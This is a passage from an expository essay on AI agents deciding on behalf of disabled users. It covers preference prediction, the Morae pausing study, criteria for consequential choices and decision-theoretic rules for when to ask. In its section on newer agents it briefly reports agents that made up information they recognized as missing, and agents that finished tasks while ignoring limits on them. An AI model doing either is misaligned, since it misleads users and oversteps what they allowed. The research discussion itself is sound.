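### Prediction by machine

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing the crude rule with a statistical model, the patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to estimate how treatment preferences vary with traits such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that traits such as a person's religion and postcode are not that person's reasons for preferring a treatment.

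In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a version that would learn from the individual patient. Developers would further train a general language model on the patient's emails, health records, questionnaire answers and perhaps purchases. Doctors and family could then ask the model which treatment the patient would want, how certain the patient would be, and how much say the family should have. Earp and his colleagues argued that this should be more accurate than relatives, whose guesses they described as hovering around chance. That description understates the relatives' accuracy, which was 68 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from chance on yes-or-no questions.

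The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal alone. Some critics argued that a decision respects a patient only if it rests on reasons the patient would recognize. Earp's group replied that nobody holds families to this standard. If a grandfather has told his grandson that he never wants a feeding tube, doctors accept the report even if the grandson doesn't know his reasons. Another objection is that people have preferences about how others decide for them. Someone might accept a prediction based on her medical questionnaire but hate one based on her old social media posts. The proposers would let people choose the sources in advance or refuse the predictor. They also conceded that doctors might give too much weight to predictions that sound confident.

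Georg Starke and Ralf Jox worried that a personalized model could default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, considered this a technical problem that experiments would settle. They pointed to an early prototype that Starke and Jox had since helped to build, which had a mean accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. Its data came from a survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland, described in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The prototype's accuracy is close to the 68 percent found for relatives in older studies, but those relatives faced different questions, so the figures do not show whether the prototype or relatives predict better.

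Researchers have tested language models more widely as "digital twins", meant to answer new questions as a particular person would. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins matched their person's answers 71.7 percent of the time, while the people matched their own earlier answers 81.7 percent of the time when asked the same questions again. Researchers often divide the first figure by the second, which gives about 88 percent here. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites a similar ratio, 86 percent, for twins that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built from interviews and surveys in 2024. The *Twin-2K-500* twins still gave the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time, which is easy to miss when reading only the ratio.

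A model can also have a low average error while capturing little about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could predict how people would answer personality questionnaires. Many of the models' predictions stayed close to the population average, even when their average error was low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the most convincing exception, and newer models may do better. Suppose 90 of 100 customers want parcels left on the doorstep, while the other ten cannot bend down and need them handed over. A program that always picks the doorstep is 90 percent accurate but wrong every time for those ten people.

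### Losing the power to object

The medical proposals assume that the patient cannot answer, but most people who use an assistive agent can, even if it takes them a while. An agent that acts on a prediction instead of asking takes away their chance to refuse.

In 1980 the highest court in Massachusetts explained its ruling on an elderly man with kidney failure and dementia. He had kicked nurses, resisted being taken to dialysis and pulled the needles out of his arm, according to *Spring, Matter of*. Staff controlled him with heavy sedation. He had left no instructions, but his wife and son believed he would have wanted to stop. *In the Matter of Spring* held that a lower court was wrong to leave the decision to them and his doctor, and barred further life-prolonging treatment without a court order. He may have been objecting to the dialysis or only confused. Sedation made it harder to find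 out which, while the debate was about what he would say if he were competent.

The best reply concerns people who cannot communicate at all. A woman in a coma loses no chance to object when her doctors consult a prediction, and the alternative may be a stranger's guess. A careful prediction from her own letters could be valuable evidence. But few people who use agents are in her position. Someone who spells out words with her eyes can object if others wait for her. A man who has no words may object by turning his head away, as Audrey Cole's son did from unfamiliar medical procedures. A helper could treat a prediction about such a man as a suggestion, try it in a small way, and stop if he pulls back.

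### Preferences formed under narrow options

Saikewicz had lived in institutions for more than fifty years when he fell ill. A perfect record of his choices would mostly have shown what the institutions offered. People who have used less restrictive services can have a similar problem. Suppose a woman spends twelve years in a care home that serves dinner at five, and then moves into her own flat. An agent that learned from her history will keep booking meals for five o'clock, though she may never have liked eating that early.

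Even preferences formed in good conditions change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30 percent changed unpredictably. Philosophers disagree about which preferences should count when the change comes with dementia. Ronald Dworkin gave authority to the earlier self, who could still run her life by her own values. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that a woman who can no longer plan but still treasures her family has values that others must respect now.

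A defender of prediction can reply that everyone's tastes are shaped by their circumstances. If a helper discounts the woman's early dinners because an institution taught them to her, he is putting his own view of her true wishes above the evidence of her behaviour, as guardians used to do. Past choices can also be informative. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared agents that learned from people's choices with agents that followed their written instructions. For about three quarters of the participants, the agent that learned from choices did at least as well. Those who preferred to rely on their instructions tended to think that agent did better, but on average they were mistaken.

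This is good evidence against ignoring the record, but it does not show that the record predicts what people would choose if they had more options. The agent can tell the woman that the restaurant also has a table at eight, without having to decide whether her early dinners were authentic.

### Other people's assumptions about disability

The first judge in the Saikewicz case listed "the quality of life possible for him" as a reason to withhold chemotherapy. The higher court firmly rejected any suggestion that his life was worth less because of his disability, and took the phrase to mean the pain and confusion of the treatment. But it was willing to consider the "supposed inability" of people like him to fear death. With so little evidence about the man himself, general beliefs about disability could easily influence the guess about what he would have chosen.

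Statistical predictors can have the same weakness. The crude rule of 2007 drew on surveys in which most Americans rated being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. People with severe disabilities often see their lives differently from how outsiders imagine them. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54 percent of people with serious and persistent disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. A language model that defaults to the majority view could similarly predict that a wheelchair user would rather watch a concert from home.

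Earp and his co-authors could fairly answer that human surrogates bring the same assumptions, and that a model trained on what a woman wrote about her own life should rely on them less. A developer can also retest and correct a model more easily than anyone can retest and correct a relative. These are reasonable arguments for testing personalized models, but testers have to report accuracy separately for disabled people. In the parcel example, the problem would not show in an overall figure of 90 percent.

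### Ninety percent right

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices a week for Ines, the switch user who needed a train ticket, and acts each time as it predicts she would. Each prediction has a 90 percent chance of being right, which is better than any result in the studies above. The agent would still make two mistakes a week on average. If the errors are independent, it would get all 20 choices right in about 12 percent of weeks (0.9 to the 20th power) and make four or more mistakes in about 13 percent. To get all 20 right in half of all weeks, it would need to be right 96.6 percent of the time.

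Real errors are often related. If the agent wrongly concludes that Ines has become a vegetarian, it may spoil five meals. With the same overall accuracy, related errors would give her more weeks with no errors and more with many. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although a dull film matters less than a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day.

The agent could act only when it is confident and otherwise ask the user. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tried this with twins that filled in surveys for paid participants. Each twin answered the questions on which its confidence was above 75 percent, about half of them, and left the rest to the participant. Its confident answers were still off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale.

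Suppose Ines's agent is right 97 percent of the time on the ten choices it is most confident about each week and 83 percent of the time on the other ten, so its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. If it decides only the first ten, it makes a mistake about once every three weeks and gets all ten right in about 74 percent of weeks. But Ines then has to use her switch to answer a question about each of the other ten.

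### A perfect predictor

If the agent's predictions were never wrong, Ines's outcomes would depend on what she wants, since a different wish would produce a different prediction. But she might not know there had been a choice, and she might have no way to stop the agent. She would then meet only one of the three conditions of authorship.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. A perfect predictor would settle only the factual question. For example, you should ask your neighbour before taking his car, even if he would certainly lend it to you.

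The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained in *The Significance of Choice* (1988) why people value choosing even when someone else would choose better. A man may want to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, because part of its meaning is that he picked it. People also resent it when others make decisions for them that adults normally make themselves, because it implies that they are not competent. This second reason has particular force for disabled people, who have often had to fight that assumption.

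The user may also have no definite preference to predict. The participants in *Twin-2K-500* matched their own earlier answers only four times out of five. Some of them may have been careless, but people also make up their minds while choosing. If Ines has no view on where to spend her holiday until she has looked at some pictures and talked to her sister, an agent that books the destination she would most likely choose before she has done so takes away her chance to form a view.

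Many users will rightly object that they do not want to deliberate about washing powder. For somebody who needs seven seconds to type a character, being free to skip a choice may matter more than making it. In a survey of 289 American adults, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that how much people wanted to hand over varied greatly from task to task. In their written answers, many were happy for an AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less automation.

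An agent may therefore decide as it predicts the user would when she has asked it to, knows roughly what it is deciding, and can take the job back. Ines is then the author of both the arrangement and the agent's choice of washing powder under it. High accuracy makes it more sensible for her to give permission, but the agent still needs it. When nobody can communicate with the user, a prediction is evidence about her wishes, and the people who act on it remain responsible for the decision.

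### When a guess becomes evidence

Prediction also has a problem that grows over time. Oskar, a hypothetical blind man who lives alone, wants free-range eggs but has never told his agent. The agent estimates a 60 percent chance that he would prefer the cheapest eggs, from caged hens, and orders those. The boxes feel alike and the eggs taste the same to him, so he does not complain.

Suppose the agent's developers assumed that a customer who gets the wrong item complains half the time, and one who gets the right item never does. The agent then treats silence as evidence that it guessed right. The odds in favour of caged eggs start at 60 to 40. After the first order they are 60 to 20, so the agent's confidence rises to 75 percent. It reaches 86 percent after the second order and 96 percent after the fourth. But Oskar would have been silent in either case, because he never found out which eggs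 he got, so the agent's confidence should have stayed at 60 percent.

An agent that stops asking once it is more than 75 percent confident would stop after the second order. Oskar's purchase history would then show a man who always buys caged eggs. Another company's agent might learn from that history. If he later fell seriously ill, the same history could help predict his medical wishes, since Earp's group listed purchasing histories among the possible inputs in 2024. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes a similar loop across society, in which AI influences people's decisions and developers train later models on the results.

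Developers could break the loop by recording where each entry came from. A purchase is evidence of Oskar's taste if he chose the eggs himself. If the agent guessed and he said nothing, the purchase shows only what the agent guessed. The agent should then give it little or no weight unless it has good reason to think he noticed. The agent could also occasionally ask about a guess it is sure of, since otherwise it can't discover this kind of mistake.

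Letting users read and correct their profiles would help too, though it may not be enough. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), people helped write descriptions of agents that would represent them, for example in trading surplus solar power. The paper warns that taking part may lead people to trust the result too much. Oskar might read a long, mostly accurate profile and approve it without noticing the line about eggs.

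## How can an agent recognize a choice that belongs to the user?

Oskar did not get to choose his eggs because his agent never asked him. An agent can ask only about the choices it notices, and users rarely point them out in their requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people often omit what seems obvious to them, even when a helper could reasonably read the request in several ways.

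### What an agent chose for four blind users

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week and recorded what it did. The participants were an accountant, a teacher, a software engineer and a school administrator, and none had used such an agent before. They used the agent to shop, book travel, edit documents and manage calendars.

They made 638 requests. A few were greetings or questions about what a site could do, and 28 asked for something impossible, such as booking a hotel on the website of Target, a department store. Of the 576 requests the agent could in principle have carried out, it reported 484 as complete. Two annotators checked the screenshots and logs and judged only 189 of those correct. Another 113 were plain failures, such as adding the "cheapest" item without sorting by price.

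The remaining 182 involved an unclear or open choice. In 107, the user had left out something the site needed, such as a travel date, and the agent left the field empty or kept the default. In the other 75, several options fitted the request and the agent picked one. The annotators counted all 182 as wrongly completed. Some of these users may have been happy with the result, but they had not chosen it.

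The researchers then went back over six tasks with each participant, three of which contained an open choice. In 95 percent of the cases with an open choice, the participants had not realized that several options were valid. The paper gives no count behind this figure, and four people with three such tasks each makes twelve cases, no whole number of which comes to 95 percent. It is safer to conclude that these four people almost always missed the choice. One said that without the interview she would not have known about the other items at the same price.

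The participants still valued the agent. In the interviews, they completed more tasks with it than with a screen reader alone, and they averaged 42 seconds per task instead of 217.

The agent also had a safety rule that week requiring it to get the user's approval before purchases, deletions and messages, but not before adding an item to a cart. It could therefore pick a flavour of water without asking. The user would have had a chance to approve the order at checkout, but might never have heard about the other flavours.

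### A rule for pausing

Peng and colleagues used these findings to build Morae, an agent that looks for open choices at every step of a task. It runs on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. At each step i, the model receives the user's request, the current screen and a record of the actions so far. It then works out three things:

- Critical actions: steps that apply something the user asked for, such as sorting by price, or that reveal whether a choice is open. Morae carries these out before it considers pausing.
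- The ambiguity indicator, A(i): the model writes questions for itself, such as "Do several items share the lowest price?", and answers each with yes, no, unanswerable or not important. A(i) is 1 if any answer is yes, and 0 otherwise.
- The information indicator, I(i): this is 1 if the agent has collected enough detail for the user to make an informed choice, and 0 otherwise.

The decision function, D(i), combines them. If critical actions remain, the agent does them. If none remain and A(i) is 0, it continues the task. If A(i) is 1 and I(i) is 0, it gathers more detail. If both are 1, it pauses and asks.

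One participant's request was to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to the cart on Target's website. With some details filled in for illustration, Morae would handle it like this:

| What the agent can see | Critical action left? | A(i) | I(i) | D(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results in the shop's own order | Yes | not used yet | not used yet | Sort by price |
| Three sweetened waters tied for the lowest price, with no ratings shown | No | 1 | 0 | Open the product pages |
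| Flavours and ratings of all three | No | 1 | 1 | Pause and ask |
| The user's answer: lime | No | 0 | not needed | Add the lime water to the cart |

When it pauses, Morae builds a small form with labelled buttons that a screen reader can read. The order of the steps matters because an agent that looked for ambiguity before sorting would find dozens of suitable waters and stop to ask about them, although the user had already ruled most of them out by saying "cheapest".

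The example also shows why an agent cannot find every open choice by reading the request. *AmbiBench* (2026) sorts requests to phone agents into four levels of clarity, from detailed to ambiguous. The sparkling water request sounds fairly detailed, but it became ambiguous only because three products cost the same that day.

The notation makes the method look more exact than it is, since every value is a judgment by GPT-4o. A(i) can be 1 only if the model generates the right question. When it outputs "not important", it is predicting what the user cares about, which is the mistake Oskar's agent made. If the model had rated flavour "not important", it would have added one of the three waters without asking.

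### How well it worked

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which contained an open choice. They compared it with simpler versions of itself and with Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent in early 2025. On tasks with an open choice, an agent succeeded only if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked.

| Agent | Success where a pause was needed | Success where no pause was needed | Precision | Recall |
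|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, told to pause when preferences are unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, writing its questions only at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came too early, and it missed about three in ten of the pauses it should have made. Telling GPT-4o to pause when preferences were unclear did little, because it rarely detected the ambiguity. But Morae did worse than Operator where no pause was needed, and its overall success rate was only slightly higher, at 55.2 percent compared with 53.1 percent.

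Precision also depends on how many tasks contain an open choice. The published rates imply that Morae paused in about 38 percent of the tasks without one. If only one task in ten contained an open choice and the error rates stayed the same, only about one pause in six would be correct. In the field study, nearly a third of the feasible requests contained an open choice, and at that rate precision would be a little over 40 percent. The test tasks came from the same four people whose other requests the researchers had used to design the method, so Morae might do worse with other people.

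### Ten users and a measure of variety

Ten other blind or low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the open-source agent behind the field study, for tasks on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs. All ten preferred Morae. On average, they completed 5.5 tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. They also made more choices that matched their preferences with Morae, 4.03 compared with 2.98 for Operator and 1.92 for TaxyAI. They took longer with Morae, averaging 129 seconds compared with 87 for Operator and 56 for TaxyAI.

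Because the researchers set the tasks, such as adding the highest-rated beer to the cart, the results do not show how often people want an agent to stop and ask during their own shopping. One participant said she was comfortable letting the agent proceed without pausing, but that other blind users might want more pauses. She suggested letting each user choose how often the agent pauses.

The study also measured decision entropy, which describes how varied a group's choices are. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the options, where p is the share of people who ended up with each option. For example, ten people might ask for the cheapest water when three flavours are tied. If all ten get lime, the entropy is 0. If eight get lime, one gets cherry and one gets lemon, it is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.92. If the three flavours are equally common, it reaches its maximum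 of about 1.58.

Entropy was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with TaxyAI. Peng and colleagues took the higher figure as a sign of greater diversity and autonomy. It suggests that Morae was not steering everyone to the same product. But an agent that picked at random from three options for each customer would also score close to 1.58, even though the customers had chosen nothing. Entropy could also be low simply because all ten people preferred lime. The number of choices that matched people's preferences is better evidence that the outcomes depended on what they wanted.

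### Do newer agents notice more?

GPT-4o and the first version of Operator are now old. Newer models complete far more tasks, but agents built on them still often fail to recognize when they should ask the user.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 everyday tasks in simulated shopping, music, email and other apps, with a language model playing the user. Some requests were ambiguous, some were impossible as stated, and some led to a step that needed approval. An impossible request can also contain a choice that belongs to the user, such as whether to take a refund or another colour when the larger shirt is out of stock.

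The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 50.0 percent of the open requests, 61.8 percent of the impossible ones and 60.8 percent of those that needed approval. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8 percent of all tasks when it had to ask for missing information, and on 78.1 percent when it had that information from the start. Much of the difficulty was therefore in asking. On the tasks they failed, agents asked only 37 to 40 percent of the necessary questions. Sometimes they recognized that information was missing and made it up.

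A request can also leave out a limit, such as which records the agent may open. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed or blurred parts of the instructions for 48 technical tasks. Agents succeeded 76.5 percent of the time with full instructions, 25.0 percent when the goal was ambiguous, and 12.5 percent when it was missing. The scoring was somewhat harsh, because an agent that asked a question got no reply and its task counted as unfinished.

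When the researchers left out the limits instead, the agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but none of those tasks respected the limits. This is partly due to the test's design, since an agent can't reliably follow a limit it hasn't been told about. But the agents seldom asked about limits, probably because nothing stopped them from finishing. A shopper who forgets to mention a nut allergy could have the same problem, because her order would still go through.

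Developers can train agents to notice more gaps in users' instructions. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and judged correctly whether to ask in about 84 percent of all cases, vague and clear. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a gap: asking about it, stating an assumption and carrying on, and showing no sign of having noticed it. If Oskar's agent had told him that it assumed he wanted the cheapest eggs, he would at least have known there was a choice.

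An agent that does not notice a choice still makes it, and its picks are not neutral. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), shopping agents were not told what to value. Every carton of milk and pair of headphones they selected was among the cheapest 40 percent.

### Ambiguous is not the same as consequential

Ambiguity in a request can be trivial. If two listings offer the same carton of milk from the same shop at the same price, few people would care which one the agent picks, and the choice is not a decision point by the definition used here.

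A clear request can have serious consequences. Suppose Ines tells her agent to delete the folder called "Old flat", forgetting that it holds the only copy of a letter about her deposit. A(i) would be 0 because there is one such folder and one way to delete it. Morae's decision function would let the agent continue, since it has no term for how serious the consequences are. Only the separate safety rule about deletions would stop it. An agent needs both checks, because the safety rule would not apply to the choice between flavours of water, where the agent adds an item to a cart but does not purchase it.

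Some requests sound clear but are ambiguous. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) includes an instruction to delete all three notes in a folder that contains four. The user may have miscounted, or may have forgotten a note she wants to keep. The agent can detect the mismatch without understanding the notes, but how serious a mistake would be depends on what they contain.

### What makes a choice consequential?

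A choice is consequential if it has lasting or serious effects on the user's body, money, home, relationships or standing, or if the user has said it matters. Software needs more specific criteria to recognize such a choice.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes grading actions by the harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. *WebGuard* (2025) rates adding an item to a cart as low severity, and sending an email or deleting an account as high. *Magentic-UI* (2025) also requires approval for actions that could affect privacy or other people.

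Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, made the most detailed list, with the help of 12 experts at a large technology company. The criteria that bear most on authorship are these:

- Effects on the user, including money, possessions and privacy.
- Effects on other people, who cannot unsee a message once they have read it.
- Reversibility, which may depend on time. A user might have two minutes to retract a message, and can usually cancel an order more easily before it ships.
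- What remains after a reversal, such as an edit history or a confirmation email.
- Whether the user can check the result. Someone who turns off the garden watering by phone may learn that it failed only from the water bill.
- Delayed effects. One expert had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language app and did not notice straight away, but it affected her learning for a long time.

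These criteria are harder to apply than they look. When annotators used the list to label recordings of phone tasks, pairs agreed 95 percent of the time on how serious an action was overall, but only 55.5 percent of the time on how reversible it was.

The answers also depend on the person. A coat with a thirty-day return period is easy to return for someone who can pack a parcel and walk to the post office, but the purchase is less reversible for Ines if returning it takes an hour of her attendant's time. Oskar can't check the colour of a shirt by looking at it, so a wrong colour may go unnoticed for months. A fixed label such as "low severity" misses these differences, as well as cheap items that matter a great deal to one person, such as the only brand of gloves that doesn't give them a rash.

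### Who should set the criteria?

At present, developers mostly decide which choices belong to the user. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for companies that build agents, divides actions into three groups. The user must take over for the last step of changing a password. The agent must always ask immediately before steps such as deleting data, sending a message, confirming a payment or taking a medical-care action. Permission in the original request can be enough for logging in or uploading a file.

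A developer's list of actions that need the user's approval protects people from the first day, including from risks they have never heard of, but it is the same for everyone. If the list includes sending messages, a switch user who sends all of hers through an agent would have to approve each one, even "running late" to her attendant. The developer may also want fewer interruptions before a purchase.

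Users know better than an agent what matters to them, and they disagree with one another. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to act as shoppers and say how far an agent could go without checking. Even when an item suited the shopper, was returnable and normally priced, and came with good information, participants withheld permission to buy it automatically in 37 of 63 judgments. An agent can therefore correctly predict that Ines will like a coat and still not have her permission to buy it.

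A simple statistical model could learn which choices each person considered their own. After training on 30 to 40 of a person's answers, it predicted their other answers with a median accuracy of 79 percent. For the one person who judged every case, a model trained on clothes did badly on hotels, and one trained on hotels did badly on clothes. The judgments were about imaginary purchases, and giving 40 answers is a lot of work for someone using an assistive switch.

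Letting users write the rules themselves works less well than one might hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 35 people to set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. In a simulated day, their rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than a system that asked other participants to approve each action. Most of the unrequested actions that got through did so because the user approved them when asked.

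One explanation is that the categories were too broad. A $3 bus fare and a $300 coat are both spending, so a careful person can hardly choose "allow" or "never" for the whole category. Rules such as "buy groceries up to $40, but ask about anything with nuts" would settle more cases in advance, but they take longer to write, and people cannot cover risks they have not thought of.

The law already sets some decisions apart. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may consent to marriage or sex, or vote, on behalf of a person who lacks capacity. The US E-SIGN Act (2000) generally gives electronic records the same standing as paper, but makes exceptions for wills and for notices of eviction or of a utility shut-off. Neither law was written with AI agents in mind, but both cover matters where a mistake or a missed message could do unusual harm. A company could not shorten a list set by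 law to increase its sales. But laws change slowly, and a long list of compulsory checks that applied only to disabled people would be the kind of overprotection that advocates of the dignity of risk oppose.

The best arrangement is probably a short list fixed by law and a cautious default set by the developer. The user should be as free to loosen that default as to tighten it. For example, Ines should be able to let the agent text her attendant without asking her, while requiring it to ask before booking any train that leaves before nine.

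## When should an agent stop and ask?

Ines cannot set a rule for every choice in advance. When she has not set one, the agent has to weigh the time she would spend answering a question against the time she might spend correcting a mistake.

### Weighing a question against a mistake

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), treated the question of when an agent should ask as a problem in decision theory. He described LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value and weighted it by its probability, and LookOut took the option with the highest expected value.

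In the simplest version, the agent has a best guess about what the user wants, and the guess is right with probability p. Acting on a right guess costs nothing, and acting on a wrong one costs L. Asking costs c in either case, and the answer settles the matter. Acting without asking therefore costs (1 − p)L on average, and the agent should ask when

(1 − p)L > c

or, put another way, when p is below 1 − c/L.

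Suppose an agent is 95 percent sure which yoghurt a shopper wants. She uses a mouse, so she can answer a question in 3 seconds and fix a wrong item in 60. If the agent acts without asking, she loses an average of 0.05 × 60, or 3 seconds. Answering would take her just as long, so the agent is at the threshold between acting and asking. Ines, who uses a switch, needs 45 seconds to answer and 900 seconds to fix a wrong item. If her agent acts without asking, she loses an average of 0.05 × 900, or 45 seconds, so her agent is at the threshold too.

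Slow input increases both the time it takes to answer a question and the time it takes to fix a mistake, but only the ratio between them affects the decision. If Ines could swap the yoghurt in 300 seconds, the agent should ask only when it is less than 85 percent sure. If the shop accepted changes only by phone and the call took her 1,800 seconds, it should ask whenever it is less than 97.5 percent sure. The ratio does not show how much time is at stake, though, since a needless question wastes 3 seconds of the shopper's time and 45 of Ines's.

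The agent also has to estimate p, and an overconfident agent asks too rarely. If the shopper's agent is 98 percent sure but is right only 90 percent of the time, it expects to lose an average of 1.2 seconds by acting, so it goes ahead. Acting actually loses an average of 6 seconds, twice as long as asking takes.

Users could replace the default values in Horvitz's LookOut, or instead set two probabilities, a lower one at which the program would start asking and a higher one at which it would act. LookOut could also learn how long a user liked to read a message before scheduling anything, and wait that long before offering help. If she did not respond to a question, it withdrew after a while. A program for switch users would need to wait much longer for a response.

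### Spacing checks over a long task

Horvitz's rule covers one action at a time. In a long task, an early error can spoil later steps, so it also matters how often the user checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise three agents that planned trips, filled shopping carts, processed invoices, edited images and played a cooking game. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the result.

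Most of them dealt with errors in the same way. They looked at the result (confirmation), went back through the steps to find where it had gone wrong (diagnosis), and told the agent how to fix it (correction). The agent then repeated the work from that step onwards (redo). Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for T[i, j], the expected time to finish a task if the user has verified everything up to step i and next checks at step j:

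T[i, j] = C + P × T\*[j] + Σ F(m) × (D + K + R + T\*[m − 1])

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. The terms are:

- C: the time the user needs to confirm the work at step j.
- P: the probability that the agent got every step from i + 1 to j right.
- F(m): the probability that step m is the first wrong one.
- D: the time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m.
- K: the time to tell the agent how to correct step m.
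- R: the time the agent needs to redo steps m to j.
- T\*[x]: the shortest expected time from step x to the end, with the best choice of later checks.

A computer can solve this by working backwards from the last step, but a two-step task is short enough to solve by hand. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability 0.8, and confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take 1 unit of time. The calculation can leave out correction time, because the user has to correct every error no matter when she finds it.

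In the first case, she has already verified step 1. Checking step 2 takes 1 unit. One time in five the step is wrong, and then she takes 1 unit to inspect it, the agent takes 1 to redo it, and she has to check again. The expected total is therefore T = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + T), which gives T = 1.75.

If she checks after each step, the first check takes 1 unit. With probability 0.8 she moves on to step 2, which takes 1.75 units on average, and with probability 0.2 she uses 2 more units and starts again. The expected total is T = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (2 + T), which gives T = 3.5 units.

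Suppose she checks only at the end. With probability 0.2, step 1 was wrong, so she inspects one step, the agent redoes two, and both need checking again. With probability 0.16, step 1 was right but step 2 was wrong, so she inspects two steps, the agent redoes one, and only step 2 needs checking again. The expected total is therefore T = 1 + 0.2 × (3 + T) + 0.16 × (3 + 1.75), which gives T = 2.95.

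A single check at the end is therefore faster when confirming costs 1. If confirming costs only 0.2, the order reverses:

| Cost of confirming | One check at the end | A check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.45 | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 2.95 | 3.5 |

Slow input changes the result here in a way it did not under Horvitz's rule. Suppose one person takes 0.4 units of time to confirm and 1 to inspect a step. Checking each step is slightly faster for her than a single check at the end, at 2.00 against 2.05. Another person takes five times as long to do both, while the agent redoes its work at the same speed as before. A single check at the end is now faster, at 7.25 against 8.00. Under this model, the agent would therefore run further without the second person's input because she takes longer to check its work.

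### The study with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested the model on 48 people from a university community. Each supervised a simulated agent in three kinds of task (shopping, image editing and the cooking game), once with checks where the model placed them and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds (13.54 percent), and 81 percent of participants preferred them.

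Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early, but increased it by 4.5 percent when the agent went wrong late. Each check took 38 percent less time on average, because people had fewer steps to think about.

This is good evidence that checking only at the end is a poor default for agents that make frequent mistakes. The agent in the study got between 87.5 and 93 percent of single steps right, and today's agents do better on many tasks. In a simulated 16-step task, the model's schedule had a check at nearly every step when the agent was right 70 percent of the time, and only one, at the end, when it was right 99 percent of the time. The study did not compare this schedule with checking at every step. The checking times came from a pilot with ten people, and anyone applying the model to screen reader or switch users would have to measure new ones.

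### Choices with no wrong answer

The model assumes that an output is either right or wrong, as Zhou and colleagues state. In some hotel bookings in their eight-participant study, the agent chose a place that cost slightly more but had better transport links. Participants had trouble diagnosing this as an error because it was not clearly wrong. A traveller who tires easily might have wanted that hotel, while one on a tight budget might not, and the model has no term for such differences in preference.

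The model also accounts only for time. Participants wanted more checks for things that mattered to them, such as planning a trip, and fewer for groceries. The model based checks on error rates, so it scheduled them frequently for shopping carts, where agents often made mistakes. It would schedule no checks along the way for an agent that never made mistakes, even if that agent were choosing where Ines spends her holiday.

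One way to repair this is to give choosing a value of its own. Let v be the time Ines would gladly spend to make a particular choice herself, over and above avoiding a mistake. The agent should then ask when

(1 − p)L + v > c

For washing powder, v may be zero. For her sister's birthday present it might be 300 seconds, so the agent should ask even if it is certain what she would pick. This fits what Scanlon wrote about presents, and it covers matters of taste that no safety list would include. Finding v is difficult because few people could state it in seconds, and an agent that estimates it is again guessing what the user cares about.

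The other repair is a fixed list of steps that always need the user's consent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the system's estimated accuracy. A fixed list prevents an overconfident agent from deciding that it needn't ask. The user can also learn the list, so she knows which steps the agent will never take without her. But a list short enough to learn will leave out the birthday present, and one long enough to include it would make the agent ask about many things she doesn't care about.

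A list of decisions the agent must always ask about works better where a mistake would be serious and most people would want a say, such as giving up a tenancy. For personal matters, it works better to give weight to the user's wish to choose. The user can set that weight roughly by topic, without numbers, for example by saying "always ask me about presents, never about cleaning products."

### What happens when people are asked too often

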